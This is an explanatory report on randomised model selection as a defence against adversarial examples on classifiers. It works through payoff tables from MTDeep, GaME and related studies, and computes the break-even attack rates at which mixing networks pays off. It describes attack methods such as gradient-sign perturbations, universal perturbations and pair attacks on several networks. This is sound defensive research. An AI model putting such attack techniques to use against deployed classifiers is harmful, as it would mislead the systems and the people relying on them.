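# Randomised model selection: trading accuracy on legitimate inputs for security against attack

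## What randomised model selection is and what it costs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam for an email. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn numerical weights from labelled examples. People who gain from a wrong label attack classifiers by altering an input slightly until its label changes. In randomised model selection, one defence against these attacks, the defender trains several networks for the same task and draws one at random, with fixed probabilities, to label each input. An attacker then has to prepare an input without knowing which network will label it. The defence lowers accuracy for ordinary users, because some of their inputs go to a network that is not the defender's most accurate one.

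### One image and three networks

Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, give the example of an attacker who makes a bank's cheque-reading machine read a handwritten 1 as a 9, and so withdraws more money than the cheque allows. The attacker changes the shade of many pixels by small amounts, and a bank clerk would still see a 1. Such an image is an adversarial example, which is an input deliberately and slightly changed so that a classifier mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. They found a close, misclassified version of every image they tried, for all the networks they studied.

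Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why such small changes are enough. The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every pixel by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, all the shifts push the sum the same way. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the sum moves by ε × m × n. For example, a 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so with an invented average weight size of 0.1, shifting each pixel by only 0.05 moves the sum by 3.92. For a neural network, the attacker instead uses the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the network's error.

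This recipe depends on the weights of one particular network. Suppose the bank owns three, A, B and C, and the attacker builds the altered 1 against A. B has different weights, so the pixel changes that add up in A may partly cancel in B, so that B still labels the image a 1. But they may not cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that lines up with one network's weights often lines up with another's well enough to fool that network too. Researchers call this transfer.

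If the altered image fools only network A, the attack succeeds every time when the bank always uses A, but only one time in three when the bank picks one of the three networks at random with equal probability. If the image also fools B, the attack on the randomised system succeeds two times in three. If it fools all three, random selection gives no protection.

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between three networks. They trained A and B, which differ in size, on one half of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and C on the other half. For each network, they distorted test images just enough to push its error to 100%, then tested the other two on those images. They did not draw networks at random, and the last column here is calculated from their published figures.

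| Attack made for | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C | Average error if the defender draws each equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 44.0% |
| B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% | 37.1% |
| C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% | 38.8% |
| A, enlarged | 100% | 98% | 43% | 80.3% |
| B, enlarged | 96% | 100% | 22% | 72.7% |
| C, enlarged | 27% | 50% | 100% | 59.0% |

An attacker who knows which network will process the image gets an error every time. Against the draw, the best of the three small distortions works 44.0% of the time. The lower rows use the same distortions enlarged from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and there the attacker is back up to 80.3%. So the protection depends on how far attacks transfer, and they transfer further when the attacker can afford a larger change. (Random noise of the same size does almost nothing: at 0.1 the three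 networks mislabelled fewer than 3% of the images.)

### What the attacker knows, and who moves first

The rest of this report uses three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified, legitimate inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of deliberately modified inputs that it still labels correctly. Worst-case accuracy is accuracy under whichever of the attacks considered lowers it most, since an attacker can usually choose among several. For the equal draw in the table, worst-case accuracy is 56.0% with the small distortions and 19.7% with the enlarged ones. These figures cover only the attacks in the table. An attacker could also build an image against all three networks at once, which the table does not include.

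The standard assumption is that the attacker knows all the networks and how often the defender draws each one, but not which network will be drawn for a given input. This is reasonable because, as Sengupta and colleagues point out, an attacker can infer the selection probabilities by probing the system or by watching its traffic for long enough. The outcome of the draw is safer, provided the defender makes a new draw after each input arrives. If the defender drew one network each morning, the attacker would have a fixed target for the rest of the day. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), which deals with people who adjust their own features to obtain a favourable decision, specifies that the system samples a new classifier for each prediction, an arrangement sometimes known as a Gibbs classifier.

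Game theory models this order of events as a Stackelberg game. Vadlamudi, Sengupta and colleagues (2016), in *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, describe a leader who commits to a strategy first and a follower who then picks the response with the highest reward, possibly knowing that strategy. Here the defender leads, and the strategy is the set of selection probabilities (called a mixed strategy). The attacker follows, working out each available attack's average success over the draw and using the best one. Against the equal draw above, the attacker would choose the attack made for A.

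Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, suggest that the leader-follower model may be too pessimistic, since real attackers rarely have full knowledge of the classifier. They let both players move at the same time instead. Their objection is weaker for a randomised system, where an attacker who knows the probabilities still has to guess which model will be drawn. The leader-follower assumption is also cautious, because an attacker who knows less cannot do better when the networks, probabilities and available attacks are the same. However, a defender who relies on it may give up clean accuracy to guard against an attacker who doesn't exist.

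### The cost to legitimate users

Write pᵢ for the probability of drawing network i, and aᵢ for its clean accuracy. The clean accuracy of a system with n networks is then the probability-weighted average

p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₙaₙ.

This holds because the draw doesn't depend on the input. A network that handles a random quarter of the traffic makes errors on that quarter at its usual rate, whether or not the other networks fail on the same images. The loss in accuracy compared with always using the best network, whose accuracy is a_best, is the sum of pᵢ × (a_best − aᵢ). No term in that sum can be negative, so the system can never be more accurate on legitimate inputs than its best network, and any chance of drawing a less accurate one lowers its accuracy.

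Accuracy under a given attack is the same kind of average, with each network's accuracy under that attack in place of aᵢ. Worst-case accuracy is the lowest of these averages.

In an invented example of the trade-off, network A labels 98% of clean inputs correctly and network B labels 90% correctly. An attack made for A reduces A's accuracy to 10% and B's to 70%. An attack made for B reduces A's accuracy to 80% and B's to 20%.

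| Selection probabilities | Clean accuracy | Under the attack made for A | Under the attack made for B | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 98% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| A 75%, B 25% | 96% | 25% | 65% | 25% |
| A 50%, B 50% | 94% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| A 25%, B 75% | 92% | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Always B | 90% | 70% | 20% | 20% |

Switching from always using A to drawing A and B equally often raises worst-case accuracy from 10% to 40% but lowers clean accuracy by four percentage points, which means 400 more errors on 10,000 legitimate inputs. These errors occur whether or not anyone is attacking, while the gain appears only under attack. Drawing B more often than A reduces both accuracies. At 75% for B, clean accuracy drops by another two points. Worst-case accuracy also falls, because the attacker switches to the attack made for B.

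Randomised selection can also lose almost no accuracy. The three networks of Szegedy and colleagues mislabelled 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.1% of the unmodified test images, so choosing among them with equal probability would have lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point compared with always using the best one. The loss grows with the gap between the networks' accuracies on unmodified inputs.

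### Random selection, voting and noise

Averaging and voting also use several networks, but they run all of them on every input and combine the outputs by a fixed rule. This can give them an advantage over random selection on clean inputs, because when the networks err on different images, the majority can be right where the best network is wrong. However, the combination is itself a fixed classifier, so an attacker who knows the networks can target it directly. A majority vote fails once an attack fools at least half of the networks, the condition that *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) uses in its analysis of ensembles.

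Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the outputs of twelve digit-reading networks that differed only in their random seeds. The average had an error rate of 91.1% on adversarial examples made for the whole group and 87.9% on those made for just one member. A single network of this type, attacked with a change of the same size, had an error rate of 89.4%. An attack on one network that defeats the average of twelve very probably fools most of the other eleven, so choosing among them at random would also gain little. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel by 0.25, about four times the smaller distortions of Szegedy and colleagues, which may account for much of the difference in transfer between the two studies.

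Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input instead of choosing among models. The defender keeps a single network, makes many copies of the input with random noise on each, and averages the predictions. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, note that this method comes with a proof that the label withstands any change up to a calculable size. Random selection has no such proof, and its worst-case accuracy covers only the attacks the defender included. Their own system falls between selection and voting. It trains many weak classifiers on different subsets of the input's features and draws several of them at random for each query. They warn that naively adding randomness to any part of a system lowers accuracy on benign inputs.

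### Where the idea came from

The idea of randomising a classifier dates back at least to 2006, when a paper by Barreno and colleagues suggested adding some randomness to the boundary between the classes. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008), in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, developed the suggestion with a formal argument and an experiment. Their argument assumes that altering an input has a cost for the attacker. In their example, a spammer gains 5 by getting a message past a filter that uses one of two boundaries with equal probability. Crossing the nearer boundary costs 3, and crossing both costs 6. A spammer who knows that the nearer boundary is in use can cross it for a net gain of 2. A spammer who doesn't know which is in use expects to lose 0.5 by crossing only the nearer one (half of 5, minus 3), and loses 1 by crossing both. The rational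 choice is then to send the message unaltered, and the filter catches it.

The experiment used SpamAssassin, a spam filter that adds up the scores of 619 rules, with 100 alternative sets of weights for those rules. The simulated attacker knew all 100 sets. With no attack, the filter missed 0.97% of spam on average. Under attack, it missed 19.55% when the attacker knew which set was in use, and 11.21% when the attacker knew only that each set was equally likely. The attack was simplified, since the attacker could lower any rule's score at will, with a penalty equal to the reduction, and no one rewrote an actual email.

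The 100 sets wrongly blocked 0.69% of legitimate emails on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37 percentage points between sets. Legitimate senders faced this average rate, in line with the formula above, so some fixed set would have blocked fewer of their emails. Biggio and colleagues warned that too much randomisation can select classifiers so poor that the advantage disappears.

Rota Bulò and colleagues extended the approach in 2016 to a classifier whose weights follow a probability distribution, and tested it on spam and malicious PDF files. On the PDF files, it detected considerably more attacks than a standard classifier when the attacker altered them, and slightly fewer when the attacks were unaltered. They attribute the robustness mainly to the shape of the boundary that their method learns, and leave open how much the randomness in the weights contributes.

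Computer security researchers had meanwhile developed their own version, moving target defence, in which a defender keeps switching between software configurations so that an attacker's reconnaissance goes out of date. Vadlamudi and colleagues applied the leader-follower model to moving target defence for web applications. In their worked example, the defender's average reward was −0.50 when it switched between configurations with equal probability and 1.14 when it used probabilities computed from the game. In 2017 Sengupta and colleagues applied moving target defence to deep neural networks, drawing one network at random for each image.

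## Measuring every network on clean and on attacked inputs

To work out the accuracy of a randomised system, the defender needs to know how each network performs on clean inputs and under each attack. A payoff table collects these figures, with a row for each network, a column for clean inputs and a further column for each attack. To fill it in, the defender

1. picks test images with known labels that none of the networks saw in training;
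2. runs every network on the unmodified images and records the share that each labels correctly;
3. builds an attack, usually against one chosen network, and saves the altered version of every image;
4. runs every network on those same altered images and records the accuracies as a new column;
5. repeats steps 3 and 4 for each further attack.

Step 4 measures transfer because testing each network only against its own attack would show how weak each one is alone, but not whether mixing them helps.

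### The two MTDeep tables

Sengupta and colleagues made payoff tables for MTDeep, their system that picks one neural network at random for each image. The tables include one attack made for each network. *HybridMTD*, a later paper, calls MTDeep the first notable work on this kind of defence.

The MNIST experiments used three networks trained on 50,000 images: a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters across the image; a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer; and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN), which processes the image as a sequence. The attacks use the gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues and shift each pixel by up to 0.3. All figures show the percentage of 10,000 test images that the network labelled correctly.

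| Network | Clean | Attack made for CNN | Attack made for MLP | Attack made for HRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1 | 11.63 | 47.54 | 74.65 |
| MLP | 98.3 | 36.37 | 1.96 | 38.10 |
| HRNN | 98.7 | 35.72 | 24.08 | 9.65 |

Each column gives the effect of one attack on every network. The attack made for the CNN transfers well, cutting accuracy to 11.63% on the CNN and to about 36% on the other two networks (35.72% on the HRNN). The attack made for the HRNN transfers less well to the CNN, which still has 74.65% accuracy, so a defender who might randomly select the CNN has some protection against it.

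Each row shows one network's accuracy under all the attacks, and the lowest figure in the row is that network's worst-case accuracy when used alone. If the defender picks the three networks equally often, the expected accuracies under attack are the column averages, 27.9%, 24.5% and 40.8%. An attacker would use the attack made for the MLP because it gives the lowest average.

The second table covers six networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Building a separate attack for every photograph would have taken too long, so Sengupta and colleagues used universal perturbations, which are patterns of pixel changes that an attacker computes once for a network and can add to any image. They took the patterns and their success rates from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which computed each pattern from 10,000 training images and tested it on 50,000 others. Each pattern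 could change a pixel by at most 10, on images whose largest pixel values average about 250.

| Network | Clean | Attack made for VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 92.9 | 6.3 | 28.2 | 51.6 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 52.6 |
| CaffeNet | 83.6 | 26.0 | 6.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 52.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 93.3 | 53.8 | 56.2 | 21.1 | 60.8 | 60.2 | 54.5 |
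| VGG-16 | 92.5 | 36.6 | 44.2 | 43.5 | 21.7 | 26.9 | 36.6 |
| VGG-19 | 92.5 | 36.0 | 42.8 | 46.4 | 26.5 | 22.2 | 42.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 95.5 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 16.0 |

These networks are about a decade old, so their accuracies are a poor guide to current systems. The tables are still good worked examples because they list every network's accuracy under every attack and are small enough to check by hand.

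### Problems with the ImageNet table

The ImageNet table appears to have its rows and columns swapped. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, each row stands for the network that a pattern was made for, and each column for the network under test. That paper's text confirms this, since it gives the VGG-19 pattern a success rate above 53% on every other network, which matches the VGG-19 row but not the VGG-19 column. Sengupta and colleagues kept every number in place but labelled the rows as the networks under test. The 26.0% printed for CaffeNet under VGG-F's attack is therefore the figure for VGG-F under CaffeNet's attack.

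When each network is equally likely to be chosen, the swap barely changes the worst case, which is 35.4% in the printed table and 34.9% after correction. But the most dangerous attack changes from the one made for VGG-F to the one made for VGG-16. The swap also changes which networks look strong. VGG-16's average over the six attacks is the lowest in the printed table, at 34.9%, but almost the highest after correction, at 46.7%. Selection probabilities computed from the printed table can therefore favour the wrong networks.

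A second problem is that the accuracies given for attacked images are probably too high. The original paper reports fooling ratios, the percentage of images whose label changes when the attacker adds the pattern. Sengupta and colleagues subtract these from 100 and treat the result as accuracy. This counts a photograph as correct even if the network mislabelled it before the attack and gives it the same wrong label afterwards.

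The clean column also seems to use looser scoring than the attack columns. Its 95.5% for ResNet-152 matches that network's usual top-5 score, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. A fooling ratio depends only on the best guess, so the drop from the clean column to the attack columns mixes the effect of the attack with a change in scoring.

### Differential immunity

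Sengupta and colleagues proposed a score, differential immunity, for how far a set of networks avoids sharing weaknesses. Write e(n, u) for the fooling rate, the percentage of images on which attack u fools network n. For each attack, find the highest and lowest fooling rates across the networks and compute

(highest − lowest + 1) ÷ (highest + 1).

Differential immunity, written δ, is the smallest of these values over all the attacks. In symbols,

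δ = minᵤ [maxₙ e(n, u) − minₙ e(n, u) + 1] ÷ [maxₙ e(n, u) + 1].

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. When an attack fools all the networks equally often, the 1 in the numerator gives a more damaging attack a lower value. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a high score means that every attack works much better on some networks than on others.

For the attack made for the CNN on MNIST, the fooling rates are 88.37, 63.63 and 64.28. The highest and lowest rates give (88.37 − 63.63 + 1) ÷ (88.37 + 1) = 0.29. The attacks made for the MLP and the HRNN give 0.47 and 0.72, so δ, the smallest of the three values, is 0.29, as Sengupta and colleagues report. For ImageNet they report 0.34, but the printed table gives 0.40. Correcting the table's rows and columns gives 0.30, only slightly better than the MNIST value.

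Because δ is the minimum over attacks, it may not reflect the most damaging one. On MNIST, the attack made for the CNN sets δ, but the attack made for the MLP does more damage when each network is equally likely to be chosen. Even a nearly harmless attack can set δ. An attack that fooled every network on 5% of images would have a value of 1 ÷ 6, or 0.17. Adding it to the MNIST table would lower δ from 0.29 to 0.17, although no attacker would have reason to use it.

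The score δ also ignores every network between the two extremes. Suppose an attack fools five networks on 90% of images and a sixth on only 10%. δ is then 81 ÷ 91, or 0.89, which is high even though an equal draw among the six would still be fooled 77% of the time. δ also ignores clean accuracy, so a defender could raise it by adding a network that resists attacks but performs badly on legitimate inputs. It is useful as a quick check for shared weaknesses, but it is a poor basis for choosing between sets of networks when the full table is available.

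### Columns that are easily left out

Adding an attack column to the table can lower the system's worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so any error from omitting attacks overstates that accuracy.

The two MTDeep tables contain only attacks on single networks, not attacks built to fool several at once. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) includes such attacks in its system, GaME. The paper uses seven defended classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Some apply random transformations to the image before classifying it, some were trained on attacked images with their correct labels (adversarial training), and some are spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses.

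They built one attack for each of the seven classifiers and one for each of the 21 possible pairs, 28 in all. The pair attack, which they call MAGE, computes the gradient for both targets, adds the two with adjustable weights, and moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the combined error. It repeats this 40 times. If a target applies random transformations, the attack averages that target's gradient over several random runs, so that the step works for most of them. (Their full CIFAR-10 table has 49 attacks, because it also lists 21 pair attacks of a variant designed to get past systems that reject suspicious images.)

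Two of the seven networks show how much a pair attack can matter: BaRT-5, which transforms each image at random, and a spiking network. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Attack | BaRT-5 | Spiking network | Equal draw between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for BaRT-5 | 17.0% | 78.5% | 47.8% |
| Made for the spiking network | 86.5% | 1.5% | 44.0% |
| Made for both | 28.5% | 8.5% | 18.5% |

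If tested only with the attacks on single classifiers, the equal draw would appear to have a worst-case accuracy of 44.0%. The pair attack lowers this to 18.5%. The pair attack is weaker against each classifier than the attack made for that classifier alone, but it works well against both, which makes it more effective against a random draw.

Rathbun and colleagues also computed how often an attacker should use each attack against the defender's best selection probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's best mix contained only pair attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, pair attacks made up about 90% of the mix. The two targets in each of these pairs had different architectures, which they think helps an attack transfer to the rest of the set.

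Their table covers no groups larger than pairs, partly because attacks on larger groups take more computation and partly because MAGE works poorly on them. In a test against three undefended networks at once, MAGE left them with accuracies of 63.3%, 31.6% and 45.5%. This is a weakness of MAGE, though, and a better algorithm might succeed.

A table can also understate the danger because its attacks are weak. Sengupta and colleagues made a third table after adversarially training their three MNIST networks against the fast gradient attack. They added a column for a slower attack, based on work by Carlini and Wagner, that refines each altered image over 1,000 rounds.

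| Network, after adversarial training | Fast gradient, made for CNN | Fast gradient, made for MLP | Fast gradient, made for HRNN | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 94.2% | 97.8% | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| MLP | 96.0% | 87.0% | 63.2% | 90.0% |
| HRNN | 95.9% | 87.9% | 93.2% | 60.0% |

The CNN labels at least 80.0% of attacked images correctly, and the HRNN at least 60.0%. Both minimums come from the last column; without it, they would be 94.2% and 87.9%.

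Rathbun and colleagues found a similar gap with Trash is Treasure, a defence that alters each image with its own attack before classifying it. An earlier attack designed for randomised defences succeeded at most 20% of the time, while Rathbun and colleagues' attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. A table that used only the earlier attack would have made this defence look strong.

Transfer between the same two networks also varies with the attack. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) computes universal perturbations without training images. Its perturbation for VGG-F fools CaffeNet on 48.20% of images, while the one in *Universal adversarial perturbations* fools it on 71.8%. So a low transfer figure may reflect a weak attack more than a difference between the networks.

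The table needs another column for attackers who cannot see inside the networks. Sengupta and colleagues describe how such an attacker can submit images, collect the returned labels, train a substitute network on them and attack the substitute. These attacks often work on the original too. Once the defender has fixed the selection probabilities, they also need to test the finished system against attacks designed for it.

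### Which images, and how many

A network's measured accuracy under attack depends heavily on whether the test set includes images that it gets wrong without any attack. In one experiment, Rathbun and colleagues used only images that all their classifiers labelled correctly before the attack. An adversarially trained network had 99.6% accuracy against an attack made for BaRT-1, another classifier that transforms images at random. In their payoff table, which did not have this restriction, the same network had 85.5% accuracy against the same attack. The 99.6% figure isolates transfer, because every error comes from the attack, but a payoff table should use the 85.5% figure because it also counts the mistakes that the network makes without an attack.

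Testing more images makes each accuracy figure more precise. If a network labels a share a of N randomly chosen images correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ N). The margin is widest when a is 50%.

| Number of images | Widest margin, in percentage points | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 | Carlini–Wagner column in MTDeep |
| 200 | ±6.9 | GaME, images held out for testing |
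| 800 | ±3.5 | GaME, images used for the payoff table |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | MNIST test set in MTDeep |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 | ImageNet test set in MTDeep |

Because the Carlini–Wagner attack is slow, Sengupta and colleagues ran it on only 20 images, so one image more or less moves a figure in that column by five points. The simple formula is unreliable for so few images. Wilson's method, which suits small samples better, gives these 95% confidence intervals:

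- CNN: 80%, with an interval from 58% to 92%
- MLP: 90%, with an interval from 70% to 97%
- HRNN: 60%, with an interval from 39% to 78%

All three intervals include the range from 70% to 78%, so the column is weak evidence about which network best resists the attack. It also contains the lowest figures for the CNN and the HRNN, so their worst-case accuracies are estimated from 20 images.

Sampling error also causes a problem when the defender uses the table to choose selection probabilities. A network that did well on the sample by chance will be selected too often, and the same table will then overstate the system's accuracy. To avoid this overstatement, the defender can keep some images out of the table and test the finished mixture on them. Rathbun and colleagues started with 1,000 images, altered all of them with each attack, used 800 per attack for the table and held out the other 200.

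They also varied the number of images used to compute the table and found that about 150 per attack gave reasonable results on CIFAR-10. On average, the accuracy predicted from the table differed from the accuracy on the held-out images by 1.73 percentage points. A single figure based on 150 images can be off by eight points, but many differences in the table are far larger (BaRT-5 and the spiking network differ by more than 60 points under some attacks), so moderate errors need not change the best mixture much.

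The result comes from a version of GaME in which up to five classifiers vote on an image, and Rathbun and colleagues leave open whether it holds for data with more categories. A smaller sample saves time mostly in building the attacks, since running all seven classifiers on the 22,400 altered images used for the full table took less than three hours on one desktop computer.

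## Why the most accurate network does not always answer

If nobody attacks, a defender does best by using the network with the highest clean accuracy for every input. When attacks are common enough, the defender does better by giving some inputs to a less accurate network, as long as that network withstands the attack that most reduces the top network's accuracy.

### The break-even point

To compare the options, the defender needs a single score that combines clean accuracy and worst-case accuracy. The attack share, written α, is the weight given to attacked inputs, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Legitimate inputs get the remaining 1 − α. The score is

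(1 − α) × clean accuracy + α × worst-case accuracy.

Sengupta and colleagues use this score for MTDeep, where α is the probability that an input comes from an attacker. For example, if 3% of inputs are attacks and every error matters equally, α is 3%. Estimating α in practice is a separate problem.

Suppose the defender always uses the best network, and the attacker responds with the attack that lowers its accuracy most. The defender then moves a small probability p to a second network, with two effects:

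- Clean accuracy falls by p × c, where c is the best network's clean accuracy minus the second network's.
- Accuracy under the attack rises by p × r, where r is the second network's accuracy under that attack minus the best network's.

The score therefore changes by p × [αr − (1 − α)c]. This is positive when αr is greater than (1 − α)c, which rearranges to

α > c ÷ (c + r).

The rule holds while the attacker's best attack stays the same. If one attack clearly harms the best network most, a small enough shift to the second network won't change which attack is best. The second network's weakness to other attacks, including the one made for it, doesn't matter yet, because an attacker gains little from targeting a network the defender rarely uses. If two attacks tie as the most harmful to the best network, the second network has to do better under both, and r is the smaller of the two gains.

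### Thresholds for the ImageNet networks

In MTDeep's ImageNet table, ResNet-152 has the highest clean accuracy, 95.5%, but its accuracy falls to 16.0% under the attack made for it. The thresholds below come from the published figures, first as printed and then with the table's swapped rows and columns corrected.

| Second network | Clean accuracy lost (c), in points | Gain under attack (r), as printed | Threshold for α, as printed | Gain under attack (r), corrected | Threshold for α, corrected |
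|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2.2 | 38.5 | 5.4% | 33.5 | 6.2% |
| VGG-F | 2.6 | 36.6 | 6.6% | 37.7 | 6.5% |
| VGG-19 | 3.0 | 26.0 | 10.3% | 38.5 | 7.2% |
| VGG-16 | 3.0 | 20.6 | 12.7% | 37.0 | 7.5% |
| CaffeNet | 11.9 | 36.0 | 24.8% | 37.7 | 24.0% |

With the printed figures, ResNet-152 should answer every input when α is below 5.4%. This rules out moving either a small or a large share of inputs to other networks. Whatever mixture the defender chooses, the attacker can still use the attack made for ResNet-152, so worst-case accuracy can't be higher than accuracy under that attack. When α is below every threshold in the column, adding any other network to the mixture loses more accuracy on clean inputs than it gains under that attack.

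Errors in the clean accuracies can change these thresholds considerably. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the network that MTDeep calls VGG-F, reports a top-5 error of 16.7%. That is an accuracy of 83.3%, well below the 92.9% in MTDeep's table. With 83.3%, c rises from 2.6 to 12.2 points and VGG-F's threshold rises from 6.6% to 25.0% (24.4% with the corrected labels). VGG-F then drops from the second-best partner for ResNet-152 to the worst. The clean column also uses looser scoring, and scoring clean images on the best guess alone would probably widen the gaps between networks and raise the thresholds.

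On MNIST the thresholds are much lower. It is worth moving some probability from the CNN, the most accurate network, to the HRNN once α exceeds 1.6%, and to the MLP once α exceeds 3.1%. Both networks' accuracy on clean images is within one percentage point of the CNN's, so using them is worthwhile even when attacks are rare.

### How far to shift

The change in score is proportional to p, so a shift that raises the score when p is 1% raises it ten times as much when p is 10%, as long as the attacker doesn't switch to another attack. The next table covers mixes of only ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, using the printed figures.

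| GoogLeNet's share | Clean accuracy | Under the attack made for ResNet-152 | Under the attack made for GoogLeNet | Score at α = 3% | Score at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.5% | 16.0% | 49.5% | 93.1 | 87.6 |
| 25% | 95.0% | 25.6% | 42.4% | 92.9 | 88.0 |
| 50% | 94.4% | 35.3% | 35.3% | 92.6 | 88.5 |
| 75% | 93.9% | 44.9% | 28.2% | 91.9 | 87.3 |

At α = 3%, sending more images to GoogLeNet always lowers the score. At α = 10%, the score rises until GoogLeNet handles about half of the images, where the two attacks do equal damage. Beyond that point, the score falls because the attacker switches to the attack made for GoogLeNet.

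GoogLeNet's best share jumps from zero to about a half as α passes 5.4%. With an even mixture of the two networks, worst-case accuracy is 19 points higher than with ResNet-152 alone, and clean accuracy is 1.1 points lower. Mixing more than two networks requires a general method, because the attacker then has several attacks to switch between.

### A worse network with a different weakness

Adding a less accurate network to the random selection can help the defender more than adding a more accurate one. Suppose the defender has only VGG-19, VGG-16 and CaffeNet, and starts by always using VGG-19. With the corrected labels, the attack made for VGG-19 reduces its accuracy to 22.2%. Adding VGG-16 would not lower accuracy on clean images, because both networks score 92.5% on them. But VGG-16 belongs to the same family and has almost the same weakness, with only 26.5% accuracy under this attack.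 CaffeNet is 8.9 points less accurate on clean images, but it keeps 42.8% accuracy under the attack.

CaffeNet loses 8.9 points more than VGG-16 on clean images but gains 16.3 points more under attack. By the same algebra, it is the better partner when α is above 8.9 ÷ (8.9 + 16.3), or about 35%.

| Equal draw between | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 and VGG-16 | 92.5% | 24.3% |
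| VGG-19 and CaffeNet | 88.1% | 32.5% |

No other split between the two VGG networks gets above 24.3% either, because whichever one the attacker targets, the other fails on most of the same images.

When α is 1, so that only attacked inputs count, Sengupta and colleagues' computed strategy uses CaffeNet for 17.1% of images and never uses VGG-16. The exact shares are unreliable because they come from the table with swapped labels. The reason for leaving out VGG-16 still holds, because VGG-16 and VGG-19 share a weakness with or without the correction.

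### When each attack destroys its target

In *A Moving Target Defense against Adversarial Machine Learning*, Roy, Chhabra and colleagues (2019) analyse an extreme case in which the defender should use the most accurate algorithm least often. They assume that each algorithm has an attack that cuts its accuracy to zero. In the simplest version of their model, every other algorithm keeps a fixed fraction τ of its accuracy under that attack. They call τ transferability, although a high value means attacks transfer poorly. An attack harms only its target when τ = 1 and defeats every algorithm when τ = 0.

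Take three algorithms with accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃ and selection probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. If the attacker targets the first, the system's accuracy is

τ × (p₂a₂ + p₃a₃).

Each attack removes its target's product of probability and accuracy, so the attacker targets the algorithm with the largest product. Suppose that is p₁a₁. Any probability on the first algorithm then earns nothing, and the defender gains by moving some of it elsewhere. This continues until no product is larger than the rest. If all three algorithms are worth using, the defender makes the three products equal, which means setting each probability in proportion to 1 ÷ accuracy:

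pᵢ = (1/aᵢ) ÷ (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + 1/a₃).

For accuracies of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.90, close to those of the three MNIST classifiers that Roy and colleagues trained, the calculation gives:

| Accuracy | 1 ÷ accuracy | Selection probability | Probability × accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.010 | 31.5% | 0.312 |
| 0.92 | 1.087 | 33.9% | 0.312 |
| 0.90 | 1.111 | 34.6% | 0.312 |

An attack removes one of the three products, so accuracy under attack is 0.623 × τ. Choosing each algorithm with equal probability would give 0.607 × τ, because the attacker would target the most accurate one and remove a larger product. The improvement is small because the three accuracies are close.

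A weak algorithm can take up more probability than it is worth. With three algorithms, accuracy under attack is 2τ ÷ (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + 1/a₃). With only the second and third, it is τ ÷ (1/a₂ + 1/a₃). Comparing the two shows that the defender should drop the first algorithm when

1/a₁ ≥ 1/a₂ + 1/a₃.

A third algorithm is worth using alongside two with accuracies of 0.99 and 0.92 if its own accuracy is above about 0.477. Few defenders would deploy an algorithm with accuracy that low, but the model counts only attacked inputs (α = 1). In the worked example, the mixture's clean accuracy is 93.5%, 5.5 points below that of the best algorithm. When legitimate inputs are also counted, the threshold rule applies again, with r equal to τ times the second algorithm's accuracy. At τ = 0.6, the most accurate algorithm should answer every input until α reaches 11.3%.

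The model also includes a cost for switching away from the algorithm currently in use. Moving probability to the second algorithm gains τa₂ per unit but incurs the switching cost, so a defender should keep using the current algorithm if that cost is at least as large as both τa₂ and τa₃. At τ = 0.6, the switching cost would have to be at least 55 points of accuracy to rule out mixing. It is probably far lower for a defender who keeps every network loaded.

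Roy and colleagues found in simulations that adding algorithms brings diminishing returns, and the formula gives the same pattern. With K algorithms of equal accuracy a, accuracy under attack is τa × (K − 1) ÷ K. Going from one algorithm to two raises this from zero to half of τa, while going from nine to ten adds only about 1% of τa.

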